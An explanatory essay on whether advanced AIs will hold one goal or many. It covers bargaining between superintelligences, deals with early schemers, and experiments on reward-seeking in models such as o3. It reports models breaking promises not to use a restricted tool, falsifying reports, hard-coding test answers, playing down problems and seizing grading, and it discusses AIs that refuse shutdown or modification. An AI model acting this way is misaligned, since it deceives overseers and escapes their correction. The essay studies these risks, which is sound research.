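The AIs that survive long enough to negotiate may not be the ones with the most appealing goals. Suppose two AIs, A and B, start with equal resources. A reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while B uses a little of its resources to make thumbtacks and grows by 9 per cent. After a century, B has 29 per cent of their combined resources. B could keep up by postponing its thumbtacks, as a patient maximizer would. An AI that looks after living people can't postpone feeding them, so it is at a disadvantage in this kind of competition.

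In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), the AI researcher Millidge asks whether competition between many AIs would eliminate all values except the drive to grow. He doubts it. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has taken over. When one species becomes common, others gain by specializing against it. He also argues that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved because groups that cooperate outcompete individuals that don't.

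Millidge thinks competing AIs might develop similar values if they had roughly equal power, dealt with each other repeatedly and remembered who had cheated. It would also have to be too difficult for them to calculate in every case whether cheating would benefit them. These conditions could fail, especially if one AI became stronger than all the others combined. Two AIs that each cared about only one product would also have less to trade than people, who want many things.

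He also considers AIs that merge into larger and larger minds. Such a mind would have to offer something to the AIs it wanted to recruit, so an AI with no interest in paperclips wouldn't join a mind devoted to them. Many AIs with other goals could also unite to stop a paperclip maximizer.

Readers doubted that this would help people. One accepted that machines might develop something like trust and affection, but saw no good reason to expect these to extend to humans. This reader pointed out that companies have reputations and make agreements, but a world of only companies would be dead. Another reader expected humans to die out in such a world before most of the interesting cooperation began.

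Competition might produce more variety than a value handshake. Plankton species keep diversifying partly because they have rivals. If all rival superintelligences merged into one successor with fixed goals, it would no longer need new forms to compete, and could meet each goal with copies of whatever used the fewest resources.

### What each party adds

A handshake that gives every party a share adds each party's patterns to the universe. If a thousand AIs, each with a hundred separable goals, made such a deal, the earlier bound would allow about 100,000 patterns. The number would be much lower if their goals overlapped or if one product could serve several of them. The deal would not make any AI vary its own products.

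Deals can satisfy the parties' values much more than they increase variety. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a future that fits common-sense ethics, while a smaller group wants to maximize total welfare. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second all the other reachable galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Parties can also share "hybrid goods", which serve two sets of values at once. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

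Such gains are less likely when all the parties' scores are linear. Each then wants as much matter as possible in its own ideal arrangement, and one arrangement will rarely be close to ideal for more than one of them. Similar values may not help. Two people who care about worship but believe in different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect linear preferences to become more common as people grow richer, because they will already have satisfied their more modest wishes.

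In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill calls trade between people with different values the most likely route to a nearly ideal future. Even so, he guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average be only 5 to 10 per cent as good as it could be. He names linear preferences, threats and concentrated power among the obstacles.

### Whether people would get a share

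People would benefit from a handshake only if someone with bargaining power cared about them. In Alexander's story, the new AI also promises to spare civilizations that might later build superintelligences, because those future AIs could punish it if it didn't. One reader objected that an AI that never exists can't punish anyone. The existing AIs could make peace and still destroy every civilization that hadn't built one yet.

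The economist Robin Hanson hoped that people could live among far more capable machines the way retirees live in a well-run country, protected by the same laws the machines used among themselves. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that AIs able to merge their utility functions wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve the laws that protected people.

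People could try to make a deal with a powerful AI, but Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* says that an AI that always wants more would probably ignore the offer and try to take over. People might have to promise it a substantial fraction of control over the future, plus extra because it couldn't be sure they would keep their word. The paper therefore focuses on deals with earlier misaligned AIs.

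The outlook is more hopeful if at least one superintelligence is aligned, meaning that it wants what is good for people, and bargains for them. It wouldn't have to be the strongest. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of all resources. On average, fighting would leave it with 0.9 per cent of the resources and its rival with 89.1 per cent, so both gain from any deal that gives the aligned AI between 0.9 and 10.9 per cent. Even if the aligned AI were certain to lose and could destroy only a billionth of the reachable universe, its rival could gain by conceding up to that much, which might be a whole galaxy. Since people now on Earth need so little, Tomasik's reasoning suggests that someone who mainly wants them to survive should care about whether the AIs reach any deal at all, however small the aligned AI's share.

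This depends on people surviving until the AIs negotiate, and on the aligned AI still having something to bargain with. If its rival could disable it in a surprise attack with almost no loss to itself, the aligned AI might get no offer. In a negotiation, it would do better to insist on territory for people or a guaranteed minimum than to accept a weight for its values in a sum of both AIs' values. It would also need a way to resist threats against the people it cared about. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, warns that aligning each AI separately isn't enough to prevent catastrophic failures in bargaining between them.

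Some safety measures could make it harder for an aligned AI to join a deal. Dai points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or modify it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. The merged successor would have to either accept human control, which the other AI might refuse, or operate without it. The aligned AI might still be able to agree to divide territory and stay under human control, but its rival would have to trust the people who could change the aligned AI's goals.

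## What current AI systems show about plural goals

Unlike the agents in the earlier examples, no existing AI clearly has fixed goals that it maximizes competently. But researchers can test whether current models have one motivation or many, and whether training tends to reduce the number. Models learn a wide range of humanlike motivations from text. Some kinds of training also seem to strengthen the motivation to score well across very different tasks.

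### Characters learned from human writing

Amodei's objection to the single-goal picture was mainly to a prediction about training. Developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. The prediction is that the model will learn to seek power in general, because power helps with nearly all of these tasks, and will then seek it in the real world. Amodei thinks people who don't build AI systems badly underestimate how often neat arguments like this turn out wrong. He allows that a model might still seek power, but perhaps as a character trait absorbed from fiction, much as some people enjoy being evil masterminds more than they care about the scheme.

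A month later, three researchers at his company set out the theory behind this view in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which compares a language model to an author. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. To predict what a character will do, it has to model what the character wants. In post-training, developers refine one character, the Assistant, by rewarding the replies they like. On this theory, the Assistant's goals and personality largely determine how the AI behaves.

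The theory explains some otherwise puzzling experimental results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The training examples mentioned neither, but someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The hostility didn't appear when the training prompts asked for insecure code, because complying with such a request is little evidence of malice.

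Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its reply, a line about hiding a secret goal. The model continued with a goal of making paperclips. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. More likely, the model was completing a story about an AI with a secret, and used the goal that such AIs often have in stories.

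It is unclear how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the underlying network might have alien goals of its own and play the Assistant only when that serves them. At the other, it might have no goals and run the character as a computer runs a program. Between these extremes, training might give the network a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. If developers rewarded the network for keeping users engaged, it could learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters had that goal.

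In one test, a model's preferences affected text outside the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user would ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to solve a probability problem if a coin came up heads and to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. They cut the message off just before the result and let the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Similar preferences appeared across 50 versions of the test, whereas the same model before post-training usually gave about even odds.

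These experiments measure behaviour and internal activity in models that developers can still retrain. Marks and colleagues think far more post-training could make models less like characters from human writing, although they didn't notice this happening in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

Even if the theory holds for much more capable models, having many goals wouldn't by itself improve the outcome, as Yudkowsky replied to Amodei. The theory is still encouraging, because motivations that come from human writing are more likely to include concern for people than motivations that arise from scratch. Later training could still remove that concern.

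### Whether one utility function fits a model's choices

A model with many motivations can still rank outcomes consistently, as a utility function requires. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models with 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each description.

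They then looked for a single set of scores that would predict the choices. Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome's score varies randomly around an average. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Each μ is an average score, each σ² measures how much that score varies, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. The probability is 50 per cent if the averages are equal, and 84 per cent if x's average is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5.

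The fitted scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three options, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

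These results are evidence of consistent stated preferences, but not of a single goal, because the fitted utility function could combine a hundred goals.

The method assigns a number even where a model has no real preference, because models couldn't answer "neither" or "it depends". If a model always picks whichever option comes first, averaging the two orders gives 50 per cent, which looks the same as indifference. The prompt also asked models to compare the states of the world that the descriptions implied. News that doctors had saved 1,000 people from a disease might imply that many more had caught it, so a model could prefer the other option without placing a low value on those lives.

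The study found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate this, the researchers fitted a curve of the form a × ln(N) + b to the model's scores for N lives from each country. On such a curve, saving 20 people instead of 10 adds as much to the score as saving 20 million instead of 10 million. Few people would defend valuing lives this way, so the curve may partly describe how the model reacts to large numbers in a question.

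If a superintelligence's goals followed such curves, it would divide its resources among those goals, like the agent with logarithmic scores in the earlier example. But the study recorded only what models said they would choose, and the models didn't have to give anything up for their choices. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of what they would do with real resources, and even weaker evidence of what a far more capable successor would do.

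### Losing the balance between several goals

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, 2025) tested whether language models would show the runaway maximizing that people have long feared from agents that learn by trial and error. The models had to manage a few numbers over many steps in simple text-based tasks. Some tasks involved homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a target, as the body does with its temperature. Others involved using a resource sustainably or balancing goals with diminishing returns.

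The models appeared to understand that they had several limited goals. But later in a run, they could start pushing one number ever higher and neglecting the rest, and they usually didn't recover. When this happened varied between runs, and with two goals, the model might end up maximizing either one.

This differs from the corner solutions described earlier, where giving everything to one goal produces the highest total. Suppose a model has to keep food and water at 50 units each, and loses points equal to the square of each quantity's distance from 50. It loses nothing if both are at 50, but with 90 units of food and 10 of water it loses 1,600 + 1,600 = 3,200 points. An agent that competently maximized this score would keep both close to 50, so a model that piles up food is failing to pursue the goals it was given.

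The cause is still uncertain. A language model tends to continue patterns in the text before it, so after a few lopsided choices appear in the record of a run, the model might be more likely to repeat them. *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a plan for follow-up work, proposes to find out when and why models collapse into pursuing one goal without limit. It includes an index of how often such failures occur and how early they begin.

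BioBlue suggests that a model that balances several goals in a short test may not keep doing so. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which could presumably keep two numbers in balance if that were its goal.

### Models that side with their grader

Developers now train models heavily with reinforcement learning. A grader, often automatic, scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each task has its own target, such as a working program or a correct proof. A model could acquire each target as a separate goal. Or it could learn a single approach to all the tasks, which is to work out what the grader will score highly and do that.

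The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The more the two copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's preferences, the more the model's behaviour depended on what it thought the grader wanted. In other versions, the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law.

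The opponent is necessary because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style may infer that users like it too, and might then adopt the style to please them.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

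| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The later version was much more honest when it thought honesty would score well, even though it believed its developers preferred a finished task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a similar result for a test in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

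The method also detected models that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. One such version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, had an average gap of 86 percentage points on a coding-style test, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The study measures behaviour, mainly on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might take its grader into account when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. The method also can't show whether a model seeks high scores for their own sake or to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself.

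The effect may not be general, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeats the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after this kind of training, and doesn't find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3.

### Why varied training might favour one strategy

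The way training works gives a general reason to expect something like the o3 result. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training strengthens a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that training selects. Such a pattern can be as small as a tendency to close every bracket in a program, and needn't involve any long-term goal. Training has many more chances to strengthen a tendency to work out what the grader rewards, because that helps with every graded task and not just with code.

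An invented example shows why the variety of training tasks matters, even when the amount of training is fixed. Suppose training lasts 100 rounds, divided equally among the kinds of task, and a habit becomes 10 per cent stronger in each round where it helps. Each specialized habit helps with one kind of task, while a general habit helps with all of them but starts a thousandth as strong. If there is only one kind of task, both habits grow equally and the general one stays a thousandth as strong. If there are two kinds, each specialized habit grows for only 50 rounds, and the general habit ends up 12 per cent as strong as either. If there are ten, it ends up more than five times as strong as any of them.

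*Physics of RL* finds the same tendency in a more developed toy model. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to dominate, but enough variety still lets it do so. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues give a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and test it on the training of real models. They argue that such measurements would let researchers compare and test ideas about how traits spread, most of which are still qualitative.

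The argument about variety depends on the model applying what it learns in one task to others. If the model had to learn separately how to please graders of code, medicine and law, each of those habits would strengthen no faster than the specialized habits it competes with.

The habits a model has before reinforcement learning also matter. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how a strategy that is already common gets more chances to earn reward and so becomes more common. A strong habit of honest helpfulness might therefore take over before grader-pleasing can spread. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* suggests that developers could use particular stages of training to remove unwanted traits, while patterns that are simple and useful at every stage remain.

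Even a successful general strategy needn't aim at reward. In line with shard theory, Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes an agent's habits without usually becoming its goal. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish away may simply get better at finding and disposing of it. This may well be true of many agents, but the o3 experiment suggests that some models come to act on their beliefs about the grader.

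Wanting high scores is only one of several simple aims that would make a model do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible make the others plausible too. Its companion piece, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes how current models write expected answers directly into their programs to pass tests, or play down problems in their work. It says this misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly resembles that of a model that aims to score well.

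If this account is right, training on thousands of targets could leave a model with one main goal, which is nearly the opposite of the view that a complicated training process produces complicated values. The account resembles the story about power that Amodei distrusts, because in both, a model comes to use a strategy everywhere after finding that it helps with every task. The o3 experiment is some evidence that training can work this way, but it concerns pleasing graders rather than gaining power.

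What a superintelligent reward-seeker would build depends on what it counted as reward once nobody was grading it. Højmark and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model that tries to seize the grading process. If it then wanted to keep its recorded score as high as possible forever, it could use any amount of matter to protect the record, like the AI that wanted to keep one car red. Current models haven't shown such a definite goal. Many of them can also act for only a limited number of steps, and a wish to do well on the present task needn't extend to the rest of the universe.

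### When one reward crowds out another

Developers may also score a single answer on several qualities at once, such as correctness and politeness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to analyse how traits change in such training, using the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution. The equation divides the change in a trait's average level into selection and transmission. Selection depends on whether the trait tends to occur in the answers that earn more reward. Transmission covers changes in the trait itself from one round to the next.

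In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems and tracked three features of its internal activity. At the start, one tended to occur with correct answers, another with wrong answers and the third with neither. These initial correlations predicted which way selection would move each feature, but not how far. Internal features are not goals, but a habit of pursuing some goal could spread in the same way.

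An invented example shows how one reward could crowd out another. A model gives ten answers. Six are blunt, of which five are correct, and four are polite, of which one is correct. Correctness earns 1 point and politeness earns 0.2, so blunt answers average 0.83 points and polite ones 0.45. If each answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its reward, the blunt share rises from 60 to 74 per cent, even though the training rewards politeness. Politeness would have to earn about 0.58 points for the polite share to stay at 40 per cent.

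The crowding out might be temporary. Once all the answers are correct, only politeness affects which ones training favours. But if the model has stopped giving polite answers by then, there are none for training to strengthen.

Developers can also teach goals one after another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents through more than 100 different sequences of tasks, then observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features strongly influenced what the agents did there. An agent's goals after training may therefore depend on which features were easiest to notice, as well as on what its developers rewarded.

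*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses a model from evolutionary economics to study two competing objectives. Many copies of an agent each choose between a task and a second objective, and in each generation people reward only one. All the copies face the same conditions, so if every copy chooses the task, the lineage dies out the first time people reward the other objective.

Suppose people reward the task in 70 per cent of generations, and each copy that chooses correctly leaves two copies. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation is

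2 × f^0.7 × (1 − f)^0.3

This is highest when f is 0.7, and the lineage then grows by about 9 per cent a generation. If 90 per cent of the copies choose the task, the lineage shrinks by about 7 per cent a generation. The formula is a product with unequal exponents, like the one that guaranteed shares to two bargaining AIs, and it also preserves both objectives.

The result changes if different copies face different conditions at the same time. If 70 per cent of them are in conditions that reward the task, the growth factor is 2 × (0.7f + 0.3(1 − f)). This rises with f, so selection favours copies that always choose the task, and the second objective disappears. Training that averages rewards over a large, mixed batch of examples seems closer to this case.

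In either case, an agent that could predict what people would reward each time would do better still, because it would choose correctly in every generation and double its numbers. It would seem to have both objectives, since it would pursue each whenever people wanted it to, but it might care only about the reward.
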